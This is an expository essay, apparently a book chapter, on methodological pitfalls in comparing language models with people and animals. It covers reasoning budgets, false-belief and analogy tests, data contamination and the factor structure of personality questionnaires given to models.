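Many language models do better if they can write out their reasoning before they answer, just as a student may easily solve on paper a problem she couldn't solve in her head. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model by Jonas Geiping and colleagues that can do extra processing without writing anything. In one question, someone puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few steps of processing, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big. With more steps, it switched to "glow sticks". The question and the model's weights were the same throughout, so the early mistake was poor evidence that it could not work out the answer.

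The length of a model's written reasoning might be comparable to a person's thinking time. In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more on problems that took people longer, with an average correlation of 0.57 within a task. Some of such a correlation could come from question length, since people need more time to read long questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) checked this for problems about finding the best explanation. Question length correlated strongly with people's response times (0.67), but the length of one model's reasoning, that of GPT-OSS-120B, still correlated with those times after the analysis removed the effect of question length.

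Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found a more detailed match between people and models in arithmetic. They compared easier and harder sums, such as those with and without carrying, in two models at three settings of "reasoning effort". The models wrote more for the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people reliably when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern.

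On arithmetic, the models wrote about the same amount whether the effort setting was low, medium or high. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting works as an upper limit, which the models seldom reached, and that training determines how much they write. They also found that the match with human response times was the same at every setting. This is weak evidence that effort doesn't affect the match, because the models' actual effort barely changed. Testers who raise the setting might also think they have given a model extra time when they have not.

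*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that higher reasoning settings often added a lot of reasoning for small gains in accuracy. For GPT-5.5 on a hard science test, going from "high" to the next setting up raised reasoning's share of the cost of generated text from 76.7% to 85.5%. Testers should therefore report how much text a model generated, as well as the setting.

These correlations can't be used to work out how many tokens equal a minute, because a model that wrote ten times as much on every problem would have the same correlation with human response times. A better approach is to vary the limit, as Bitterman did, instead of trying to equate it. The tester could give people and models several limits each, and raise them until accuracy stops improving. The accuracy each finally reaches would be a better measure of competence than a score at any one limit, and the scores at lower limits would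 show how much each depends on time. Cost is one of the few units that people and models share. According to *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, o3's high score on the ARC puzzles cost close to $5,000 per puzzle in computing.

Scoring the best of many attempts can reward luck. Someone who guesses among four options has a 99.7% chance of being right at least once in twenty tries. This kind of scoring is more defensible when there is a way to check which attempt is right. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested a model on formal mathematical proofs, which a program can check. On one set of problems, a single attempt with full reasoning solved 34.8%, while several attempts without it solved 36.4% and used about a quarter as much text.

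A valid proof is valid however many attempts came before it, so this is a fair measure of what the model and the checker can do together. But comparing the result with that of a student who hands in one proof, and has to decide for herself whether it is sound, would be fair only if she had the same checker and could keep submitting.

Whether a tool is fair depends on what the test is for. A calculator defeats the purpose of an arithmetic test, but in a physics exam it may only prevent slips. Python is harder to classify, because a model can use it for a tedious calculation or to search through possible answers until one fits. o3 solved many more puzzles presented as images when Beger and colleagues let it use Python, but the people in their study had no computer. A closer comparison would give the same tools to people who can program. The tester would also need to read the code to see which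 part of the puzzle it had solved.

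## Right answers for the wrong reason: false-belief and analogy tests

Test designers try to block shortcuts, but they mostly think of the ones available to the people they plan to test, and a new kind of test-taker may have others. Clever Hans, the horse, read answers off his questioner's movements, which nobody would have thought to stop a schoolchild from doing. Language models have learned from a huge amount of human writing, including discussions of many psychological tests, so they may reach right answers in ways that no child or ape can.

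### The false-belief story

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. Psychologists usually test it with a false belief, because when people believe the truth, an observer can often predict what they will do from the facts, without thinking about their beliefs.

In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children stories like that of Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reports that none of the children aged three to four pointed to the right place in both of two such stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

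Forgetting explained few of the mistakes. Four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly could still remember the first hiding place about 80% of the time. Children who answered correctly also seemed to grasp what followed from Maxi's false belief. They said 85% of the time that he would direct a friend to the cupboard, where he thought the chocolate was, or a rival to the drawer, where it really was.

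Even children may have a short cut, though. A child could reason that Maxi did not see the move, so he doesn't know where the chocolate is and will look in the wrong place. If there are only two places, that must be the cupboard. Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (2021) describes a version with a third place, where this reasoning leaves two possible answers. By that test, children do not reliably understand false beliefs until they are six or seven. A third place also gives the child more to keep track of, so lower scores alone would not prove that children had used the short cut. It would be better evidence if the children who failed chose the two empty places about equally often.

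### Watching where infants look

The story requires a child to follow two characters and answer a spoken question. In 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra tried to remove these demands by tracking two-year-olds' eye movements. A woman behind a panel watched a puppet hide a ball in one of two boxes. While she was turned away, the puppet took the ball out and left with it. When she turned back, most of the 20 toddlers looked towards the box where she would expect to find the ball. Many psychologists took this as evidence that children understand false beliefs years before they can pass the story test.

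Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated the experiment with almost the same videos and with two of the original authors on the team. They tested 160 toddlers and kept the 49 who met the original criteria. Of these, 22 looked first to the correct side, about as many as expected by chance.

Even in the practice videos, in which the woman knew where the ball was, only 49 of the 90 toddlers who had paid attention looked to the correct side. If toddlers do not predict what a person will do when no false belief is involved, their gaze cannot show whether they understand false beliefs. Kampis and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about whether infants have a theory of mind.

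A larger collaboration tried a simpler contrast, between someone who knows where an object is and someone who doesn't. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports that where 703 adults looked differed between the two cases as predicted, but where 521 toddlers looked did not. The toddlers may not have understood the difference, or the videos may not have prompted them to show that they did.

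### Apes and King Kong

Apes had repeatedly failed false-belief tests in which they had to choose between containers of food. *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016) adapted Southgate's method for chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. To hold the apes' attention, the team filmed fights between a man and someone in a King Kong suit. In one film, King Kong stole a stone and hid it in one of two boxes while the man watched. The man left, King Kong took the stone away, and the man came back and reached towards a point midway between the boxes.

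In some versions, King Kong moved the stone to the other box before the man left, and in others he moved it afterwards. An ape that always looked at the first box, or always at the last, would be wrong in half the versions. Of the 22 apes that looked at either box, 17 looked first at the one where the man should have expected the stone (p = .016). In another film, King Kong himself hid in one of two haystacks, and 20 of 30 apes looked first at the correct one (p = .098). The pattern was clearer among the 29 apes that saw both films (p = .001).

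The sample was small, and the same method later failed with toddlers. But that doesn't refute the ape result, because the toddlers may have found a puppet and a ball less engaging than the apes found King Kong.

### Povinelli's problem

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli argued that experiments like these cannot show that an ape thinks about minds. Beliefs are invisible, so the ape would have to infer what the man believes from something visible, such as which box he was facing when the stone went in. But if the ape has learned that people return to the last box they faced while something was put in it, it can predict the man's reach directly from that cue. A theory of mind adds a step between the cue and the prediction without changing the prediction.

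Krupenye and colleagues admit that their apes could in principle have been following a rule that people search for things where they last saw them. They reply that this rule alone would not explain all the other evidence about apes, and that their apes had never seen anyone attack a person in a King Kong costume who was hiding in a haystack. But a general rule about searching would cover haystacks too, so the novelty of the scene is a weaker reply than it seems.

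The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested an even simpler explanation, that movement in the films had drawn the apes' eyes and no social reasoning was involved. When the team replaced the actors with inanimate objects, the apes made far fewer anticipatory looks and showed no significant preference for the correct place. This result counts against Heyes's explanation but not Povinelli's, because a rule about how people behave would not apply to objects.

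Heyes had also proposed a test aimed at Povinelli's problem, in which an animal tries out a barrier for itself and then watches someone else go behind it. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues gave some apes an opaque screen and others a screen that looked the same from a distance but was see-through up close. All the apes then watched the same film, in which the man hid behind the screen while King Kong moved the stone and took it away. The apes had never seen how anyone else behaved behind such a screen, so they could not have learned a rule about it by watching.

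The apes that had found the screen opaque spent more of their looking time on the box where the man had last seen the stone. Those that had seen through it showed no preference, as we would expect if they thought the man had watched the stone disappear. The difference was significant (p = .033, with 30 apes). But the apes' first looks, which the 2016 study relied on, did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .46).

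Someone who agrees with Povinelli could still say that the apes had learned that the screen blocks the line from eyes to objects, and combined this with a rule about where people search. But an ape that works out from its own experience what someone else has a clear view of already has much of what we mean by knowing what others can see. The experiment is decent evidence that apes can do this, but weaker evidence that they represent a belief as false.

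Newer work measures pointing, which apes do on purpose. Townrow and Krupenye (2025) found that bonobos pointed more for partners who didn't know where food was hidden than for partners who did (*Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*). Pointing is a useful measure because it doesn't depend on eye-tracking, but the study tested ignorance rather than false belief, and a bonobo could have learned to point whenever its partner's view had been blocked.

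According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers often treat behaviour reading as the default explanation. That default needs support of its own, as does Macphail's assumption that species are equally intelligent. If a behaviour-reading rule needs a new clause for each experiment, it loses much of its appeal as the simpler explanation.

### The same stories given to language models

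In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3.5 had solved 93% of a set of false-belief tasks. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes that as the level of a nine-year-old. In one kind of task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate.

Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, replied within weeks by changing small details that reversed the right answer. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), he made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often still gave the answer that fitted the original story after such changes. A model that had learned only that characters in stories about mislabelled bags believe the label would pass Kosinski's version and fail Ullman's in this way.

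Kosinski's published study (2024) used a stricter test. Each of its 40 tasks contained eight stories, including some in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight right. The GPT-3.5 version that had earlier scored 93% solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds. Strict scoring explains some of the fall, because a model that got each story right 93% of the time, independently, would get all eight right only 56% of the time. But 20% is much lower than 56%, so the original stories had probably made the model look more capable than it was.

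True-belief stories are useful because they require nearly the same reading and memory as false-belief stories. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends starting with them to distinguish a model that can't follow the story from one that follows it but ignores what the character knows.

#### A failure caused by caution

Models can also fail for the wrong reason. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues gave several kinds of test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but it did badly on *faux pas*. These are remarks that hurt someone because the speaker doesn't know something. In a typical story, a guest tells her host that the curtains are horrible, unaware that the host has just bought them. When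 asked whether the guest knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to say that the story didn't make it clear.

This is strictly true, since the guest might have been rude on purpose. Strachan's team therefore asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 then did very well. It had apparently made the inference before but hadn't given it as its answer. Llama 2 had beaten people on the original question, but its advantage disappeared when the team varied the stories so that the speaker probably did know. It had apparently tended to say that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story.

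#### Harder stories and a game

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 models with downloadable weights, sums up earlier work in much the same way. Models usually respond to what a character believes, but less reliably than people do, and small changes to the story can lead them to answer incorrectly.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites a study in which Melanie Sclar and colleagues used a program to generate stories where characters come and go, talk to each other and move things. The program searched for stories that models found difficult. On the ones it selected, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was never right. These scores show gaps in the models' success, but they don't estimate how often the models would fail on ordinary stories. Researchers would need to test people on the same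 stories to find out whether the gaps are peculiar to models.

A game can test whether a model uses what it infers about others. In Decrypto, a player gives hints that a teammate should understand and an opponent should not, so it helps to consider what each of them knows. Sahin and colleagues report that the language models in a 2026 study did worse than both people and simple programs based on similarity in word meaning. Since these programs have no theory of mind, skill with word associations evidently helps in the game, and a poor score is weak evidence about whether a model understands others.

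#### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

Sahin and colleagues looked inside two models to see how they passed simple false-belief tests. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and then the owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matching story without any belief, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the model must say where the picture shows it. This control goes back to Deborah Zaitchik, who gave children "false photographs" in 1990. A third version used Python code, where a copy of a list keeps its old values when the original changes, but a second name for the same list shows the new ones.

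The team recorded the output of one attention head while the model read one version of a prompt, inserted it while the model read another version, and measured how much the answer shifted. In Qwen2.5-14B, one set of heads responded to whether a belief, photograph or copy was out of date, and a later set retrieved the answer. The effects across heads were similar for beliefs and photographs (a correlation of .76) and more similar for beliefs and code (.90).

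The first set of heads also worked across tasks. When the team changed the heads' activity using the difference between out-of-date and current photographs, the model's answers about beliefs shifted slightly more than when the change came from the belief stories themselves. A change taken from code had about three-quarters of the effect.

In people, a brain region near the right temple and ear responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs, though some studies dispute how specialized it is for beliefs. Qwen passed the false-belief stories using mechanisms that it also used for Python code. It may still have other mechanisms specific to beliefs, and the stories were short and regular. But passing them is no better evidence that Qwen thinks about minds than passing the false-photograph test.

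Whether that makes it a right answer for the wrong reason depends on what theory of mind means. If it means predicting what someone with out-of-date information will do, a general method for handling out-of-date records is a good way to do part of it. But if it means a capacity devoted to other minds, which many neuroscientists think people have, these stories cannot detect it in a model.

### Number grids and scrambled alphabets

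The dispute over analogies has followed a similar course, with better data from people. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) wanted to give GPT-3 a test like Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete a grid of shapes. GPT-3 could not process images, so they wrote new puzzles with digits. In an easy one, the rows were 4 4 4, then 7 7 7, then 1 1 and a blank. Harder ones combined up to three rules.

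Webb and colleagues also used letter-string problems. For example, if *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, then *i j k l* should change to *i j k m*. On both tests, GPT-3 did better on average than students at the University of California, Los Angeles, though the best student solved every digit puzzle they were given. GPT-3 also tended to do worse on the same problems as the students, and its accuracy across kinds of letter-string problem correlated with theirs at .70. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had developed a general ability to reason by analogy.

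GPT-3 and the students both did worse when a puzzle combined more rules, but this similarity is weaker evidence of a shared capacity than it seems. Almost any solver that sometimes misapplies a rule would also do worse on those puzzles.

#### Lewis and Mitchell's variants

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) changed features of analogy problems that should not matter to someone who understands the rule. In the digit puzzles, they moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random position or replaced the digits with other symbols.

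| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Both models scored higher than people on the original puzzles. When the blank was moved, people did slightly better, but the models' accuracy fell by about 33 percentage points. A model can treat the puzzle as text to continue when the blank comes last, as it was trained to do, but otherwise it has to apply the rule to an earlier place in the grid. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple puzzle, so it probably understood the format. GPT-3.5 located it in only six, so its lower score is harder to interpret.

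For the letter strings, Lewis and Mitchell gave test-takers a new alphabet to use, with some letters out of order or with symbols instead of letters. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed about the same across alphabets, while the GPT models' accuracy fell. Across all these alphabets, people averaged 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%.

They also used stories to test analogy, asking which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third. GPT-4 was right all 18 times when the correct story came first, but only 13 times out of 18 when it came second. People were right 78% of the time in either order. The order of the options has nothing to do with analogy, but a researcher who always put the right answer first would have given GPT-4 a perfect score.

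#### Webb's reply

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that a scrambled alphabet adds an auxiliary demand. The solver has to count to find each letter's position in the new alphabet, and language models were known to be bad at counting. When GPT-4 was allowed to write and run code, it did about as well as people. It mostly used the code to look up positions, without being told to.

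GPT-4's mistakes also became more reasonable. In one type of problem, swapping two letters puts a string in the order of the new alphabet. The intended rule is to sort the letters, but "swap the second and fourth letters" also fits the example. GPT-4 followed an alternative rule like this in 46% of its errors, compared with 39% for people in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

Lewis and Mitchell object that the problems don't require counting. A solver can find the letter after *b* by locating *b* in the list and reading the next one. Their checks support this, since GPT-4 could almost always name the letter before or after a given letter in the new alphabets. But naming one neighbour is easier than comparing two strings, working out what changed and finding the right neighbours, all before writing any of the answer.

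Webb and colleagues' own comparison cannot show that counting was the obstacle, because it changed two things. They told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it had no code, but let it reason at length in writing when it did. Either the code or the written reasoning could have raised its score. A third version, with written reasoning but no code, would have separated the two explanations. Their best evidence that counting was the obstacle is that GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong on problems that required adding a letter two places along, and in those nine it had not used code to check the distance between letters.

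Results from newer models have made much of the argument out of date. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five of these models the full set of scrambled-alphabet problems that Webb's team had used. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the problems with letters one place apart and 97% of those with letters two places apart, while GLM-5.3, the weakest of the five, solved 59% and 30%. People had averaged 51.5% on the two-place problems. The earlier failures on scrambled alphabets therefore showed a real weakness in the models of 2023, but not a fixed limit of language models.

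### Contamination

The results for GPT-5.4 have a possible flaw that GPT-3's did not. All of the problems use one scrambled alphabet, which Hodel and West (2023) had published in *Response* about three years earlier. The problems and answers were online and could easily have entered the training data of a model released in 2026. This problem, called contamination, has no close equivalent in animal research, because animals cannot learn a test's answers from published papers.

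Memorisation can inflate a score. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40% of a test's items and can solve half of the rest. It will score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. On new items of the same difficulty, it would solve only 50%.

Webb and colleagues ran two checks of this kind in 2024. They wrote problems in a second scrambled alphabet and found that GPT-4 with code did almost equally well. They also tested an older version of GPT-4 whose training data ended before Hodel and West's problems came out. Without code, the older version did about as well as the newer one. These results make it unlikely that GPT-4 had memorised the answers. Long and colleagues could run the first check on GPT-5.4 by drawing a new alphabet at random.

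New items do not solve every problem, though. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval", where a model pieces together an answer from similar questions in its training data. False-belief stories are especially vulnerable to this because psychologists have published so many versions. Changing Maxi to Priya and the chocolate to a set of keys makes a new story with the same plot. Webb's digit puzzles were new in more than their surface details, but GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's success on them still seems to have depended on where the blank was.

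### The gaming problem

In 2023, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch described a related difficulty in telling whether an AI system has feelings, called the *gaming problem*. A model can learn from human writing how people in pain behave, whether or not it feels anything. The same problem applies to the game in which models gave up points to avoid pain. "Gaming" does not imply that the model intends to deceive anyone.

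The problem reaches beyond feelings. How much a pass tells us depends on how often test-takers without the capacity would pass too:

odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass | capacity) / P(pass | no capacity)

Suppose 90% of children who understand false beliefs pass a test, and 10% of those who don't. A pass then multiplies the odds that a child understands by nine, which should raise our confidence from 50% to 90%. Now suppose 90% of models with the capacity pass, but so do 60% of models without it, because they have learned how people complete such stories. A pass then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises our confidence from 50% to 60%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for models, which is a large part of the difficulty.

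New test items can expose contamination, because contamination involves particular items the model has already seen. They are much less useful against gaming, because the model has learned a general way of writing as people do. For the same reason, human-like mistakes are weaker evidence in a language model than in an ape, which cannot have learned them from our books.

How much the wrong reason matters depends on the capacity being tested. Any method that gives the right sums counts as arithmetic, but a system that imitated complaints of pain perfectly might still feel nothing. Reasoning by analogy is more like arithmetic, since a model that solves new kinds of analogy has to find the relation somehow. Theory of mind resembles both. Predicting where Maxi will look has a right answer, but a model could easily learn from novels to sound as if it understands how Maxi feels.

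### What a good control changes and keeps

A good control changes the answer the shortcut gives and keeps everything else the task requires. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched one wooden shape with eyes help a second shape up a hill, and another push it back down. Almost all of them then reached for the helper. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes how a second team, led by Damian Scarf, noticed that the climbing shape bounced when it reached the top but never after it had been pushed down, so infants may just have liked the bouncing. When the team made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, infants tended to choose the shape that had pushed it down. When it bounced in both places, they chose each shape about half the time.

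The original team replied that Scarf's videos also differed in ways that could have hidden the climber's goal. If so, the control had removed a cue that infants needed to recognise helping, and their failure to prefer the helper was weak evidence that they lacked that ability. A later study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper, so the original result now looks doubtful whether or not the bouncing influenced infants' choices.

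Researchers who alter a test for language models face the same risk. Ullman's transparent-bag story is a good control in most respects, because it changes the right answer while keeping nearly the same length and wording. But a careless reader can fail it as well as one with no theory of mind. Researchers should therefore give the altered version to people too, and Strachan's team found that some people also fail on altered stories. Hodel and West tested people on their scrambled alphabets to check that the new problems were valid, rather than to set a standard for GPT-3.

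If people's scores fall as much as a model's, the variant may just be harder. This happened on some of Lewis and Mitchell's problems. People handled an alphabet of symbols well in the simplest problems, but their scores dropped sharply when the problem also required another step, such as reversing the order. On the most complex problems, with three such steps, people averaged 26% and GPT-4 20%, with little difference between the ordinary alphabet and the altered ones. These scores were too low to fall much further, so the models' similar scores across alphabets are not evidence of robust reasoning.

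Even when only the model's score drops sharply, the cause may be a task demand that is harder for models than for people. Scoring each part of the answer separately can help identify that demand. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes letter-string problems in which the first letter had to be replaced by the one before it in the alphabet and the others had to stay the same. After two examples, a Gemma model got the unchanged last letter right every time but the changed first letter only 23.6% of the time. The model had at least learned which letter to leave alone and had trouble producing the one that changed, but scoring only the whole string would have suggested that it had missed the pattern entirely.

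Passing a variant is also limited evidence, because it rules out only the shortcut that the variant blocks. When Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with symbols, GPT-4's accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. A researcher who had tried only that change would have called GPT-4's reasoning robust and missed the effect of moving the blank.

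## Do test scores have the same structure in models as in people?

Researchers can expose a shortcut in a single puzzle by testing a variant of it. They can examine a whole test with factor analysis and tests for differential item functioning, to see whether its items go together in models as they do in people. A language model can answer a 300-item questionnaire repeatedly, in minutes each time, so the data seem plentiful. Some of the most thorough analyses have used personality questionnaires, but the problems researchers encountered also affect tests of ability.

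### What counts as a sample of models?

A loading describes how answers vary across test-takers, so a researcher has to decide what counts as one test-taker. Studies of language models have used three kinds of sample.

| Sample | What makes the answers differ | What a common factor could show |
|---|---|---|
| One model, run many times | Random choice of words | Which answers vary together within that model |
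| One model playing many people | The descriptions of people in the prompt | What the model has learned about how people's traits go together |
| Many models | Differences in size and training | How models differ from each other |

Only a sample of many models, not many runs of one model, resembles a sample of people. A single model can answer a questionnaire slightly differently each time because it picks its words partly at random, but the way one test-taker's answers vary need not match the way test-takers differ from each other. For example, tall adults tend to have big feet, but measuring one adult a hundred times would show no link between height and foot length, only small measurement errors.

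In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2026), Tom Sühr, Florian Dorner and colleagues gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times. One item, about being inventive, is meant to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in GPT-4's answers. Squaring these loadings shows that the trait accounts for 36% of the variation in people's answers to the item and about 6% in GPT-4's. The researchers also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

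They conclude that this item cannot measure GPT-4's personality. That may be true, but they compared one model's random variation with the differences between 470 people, which is little evidence about whether models differ from one another in open-mindedness as people do. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, and did so because nobody has worked out what a representative sample of models would be.

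The same paper also notes that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard were built from very few pre-trained ones. Developers take a model already trained on a huge body of text and train it further for chat, code or another language. Ten models built from the same one share most of their training. If the original text happened to contain a lot of algebra and a lot of chess, all ten will tend to be good at both, and a researcher who counts them as ten independent cases will see a strong link between algebra and chess.

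Survey statisticians have a standard correction for averages from samples that come in clusters like this:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of test-takers, m is the number in each cluster, and r is how alike the members of a cluster are, from 0 to 1. With 100 models in ten families of ten, and an r of 0.8, the effective sample is 100 / 8.2, or about 12. Nobody knows the right r for language models, and it probably differs from test to test. Models from separate companies aren't fully independent either, since they learn from much of the same public text.

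Even a set of unrelated models would not represent any obvious population. Psychologists who calibrate a test for English-speaking adults sample from a population that exists independently of the test. A leaderboard contains whatever developers chose to upload, including tiny models and models made only for writing code, and developers keep adding more. Without a clear population to represent, researchers have no standard for deciding whether to leave out the smallest models, even though doing so could change every correlation in the analysis.

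### Agreeing with opposite statements

Personality questionnaires often include *reverse-keyed* items, worded so that agreement counts against the trait. Someone who agrees that she is extraverted should disagree that she is introverted. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) used such items to measure how readily three models agreed with statements regardless of content. On their scale, a respondent who strongly agreed with every statement would score 4, and one who answered consistently would score 0.

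In a sample of about a million people, the average score was close to 0. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 scored 1.5, and GPT-4 scored 0.6. GPT-4's score was higher than 89% of people's, which is unusual but well within the human range.

Sühr and colleagues then had each model answer another questionnaire 100 times, playing a different person each time. In people, its 60 items fall into five groups, one for each of the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. None of the three models produced five clean groups. This is a failure of configural invariance for anyone who wants to use these models in place of human respondents. The result is only weak evidence about the models' own traits, because the differences between the answers came from the characters they were playing.

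### When the data cannot test invariance

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, gave two questionnaires to 365 people and about 400 times to each of three GPT models. They varied the models' *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable word. They wanted to compare the factor structures, but the analysis broke down at several points:

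- GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer every time to some items, so the researchers could not analyse its answers at all.
- On a questionnaire about traits such as sadism and entitlement, the other two models' answers had too little in common to contain any factor.
- On a general personality questionnaire with six traits, the program estimated impossible correlations, above 1, for GPT-3.5 and never reached a solution for GPT-4.

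The six-trait model did not fit the human data well either. Its CFI was 0.75, far below the 0.90 that researchers usually require, so the human results were a weak basis for comparison. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that they could not run the standard test of invariance, but they still suggest that the traits may not exist in language models. Their data can't support much of a conclusion about this. A test of invariance needs usable data from both groups, and it fails when the same measurement model does not fit both. Here, the data from the language models were mostly unusable. They also came from repeated runs, which might have shown no human-like factors even in a language model with a strong personality.

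In a looser, exploratory analysis, items mostly grouped by trait in people, but in both GPT models the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. We would expect this if the models agreed with items more in some runs than in others, because agreeing with everything moves all the reverse-keyed scores in the same direction, whatever the items are about.

The total scores looked much more reassuring. In people, honesty and humility correlated negatively with all four darker traits, between −0.33 and −0.57. GPT-4's totals also correlated negatively, between −0.22 and −0.24. A researcher who checked only these correlations, part of what Cronbach and Meehl called the nomological network, could have counted them as evidence that the questionnaires worked for GPT-4.

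Refusals can also make a test of invariance impossible. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites refusal rates of nearly 30% for major models on standard human scales. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues recorded refusals as "neutral", which keeps the data complete but treats declining to answer as having no opinion.

### Trait or response bias?

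Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, avoided the trouble with repeated runs by counting each of 56 models as one respondent. They assumed that an answer depends on a trait, θ, and on a *response bias*, b, which is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item says. On a scale with midpoint m, a respondent's average answers are then

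ordinary items: θ + b

reverse-keyed items: 2m − θ + b

On a five-point scale, the midpoint m is 3. Someone with a trait level of 4 and no bias averages 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reverse-keyed ones. Someone with a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1 averages 4 on both. Across respondents, differences in the trait move the two averages in opposite directions, while differences in bias move them in the same direction. The share of the variation that comes from bias is therefore (1 + ρ) / 2, where ρ is the correlation between the two averages.

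| | Correlation across the Big Five traits | Share due to bias |
|---|---|---|
| 20,993 people | −0.69 to −0.82 | 9–16% |
| 56 models | +0.61 to +0.81 | 81–90% |

Five of the models gave the same number in answer to every item. Without them, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74.

Some of the 56 models were related, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference between models and people. For neuroticism, the correlation was +0.68 in models and −0.82 in people. Even if the 56 models counted as only 12 independent ones, the 95% interval around +0.68 would run from about 0.17 to 0.90, far from the human value. This is strong evidence that the questionnaire does not separate models from one another the way it separates people.

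It is weaker evidence that models have no personality. If a teacher measures equally tall pupils with a bad tape, nearly all the variation will be error, but the pupils still have heights. Companies train their models to be similar kinds of assistant, so the models' traits might hardly vary. The estimated traits clustered near the middle of each scale, which gives little sign of a strong shared personality, but Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no lasting dispositions. The questionnaires may be wrong for models, since an item about enjoying parties, for example, assumes that the respondent can go to one.

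#### Reliable scores that measure a bias

Psychologists often judge a test by its *internal consistency*, or how closely its items agree with each other. Meyer and colleagues compared this across 29 instruments, including tasks in which the respondent chooses between gambles. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the usual index, Cronbach's α, was between 0.85 and 0.96 for models, which a psychologist would normally consider very good. On instruments with a balance of ordinary and reverse-keyed items, the models' consistency fell to about zero, and α was −0.52 on one behavioural task. Across the instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated −0.95 with consistency in models and −0.41 in people.

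If the risky gamble in a choice task is always labelled B, a model that tends to pick B will seem consistently bold. The same kind of bias can distort tests of ability. GPT-4 favoured the first option on Lewis and Mitchell's story analogies, so it would have looked clever if the right answers had usually come first. Most designers of ability tests vary the position of the right answer for this reason.

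The bias was smaller in more capable models. On a set of instruments with enough items of both kinds, its average size was 0.48 for models with downloadable weights and 0.23 for the ten proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4, compared with 0.09 for the average person. The bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' training data contained more about personality tests. If so, some of the apparent improvement on the personality questionnaire could come from contamination.

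### One component across 45 questionnaires

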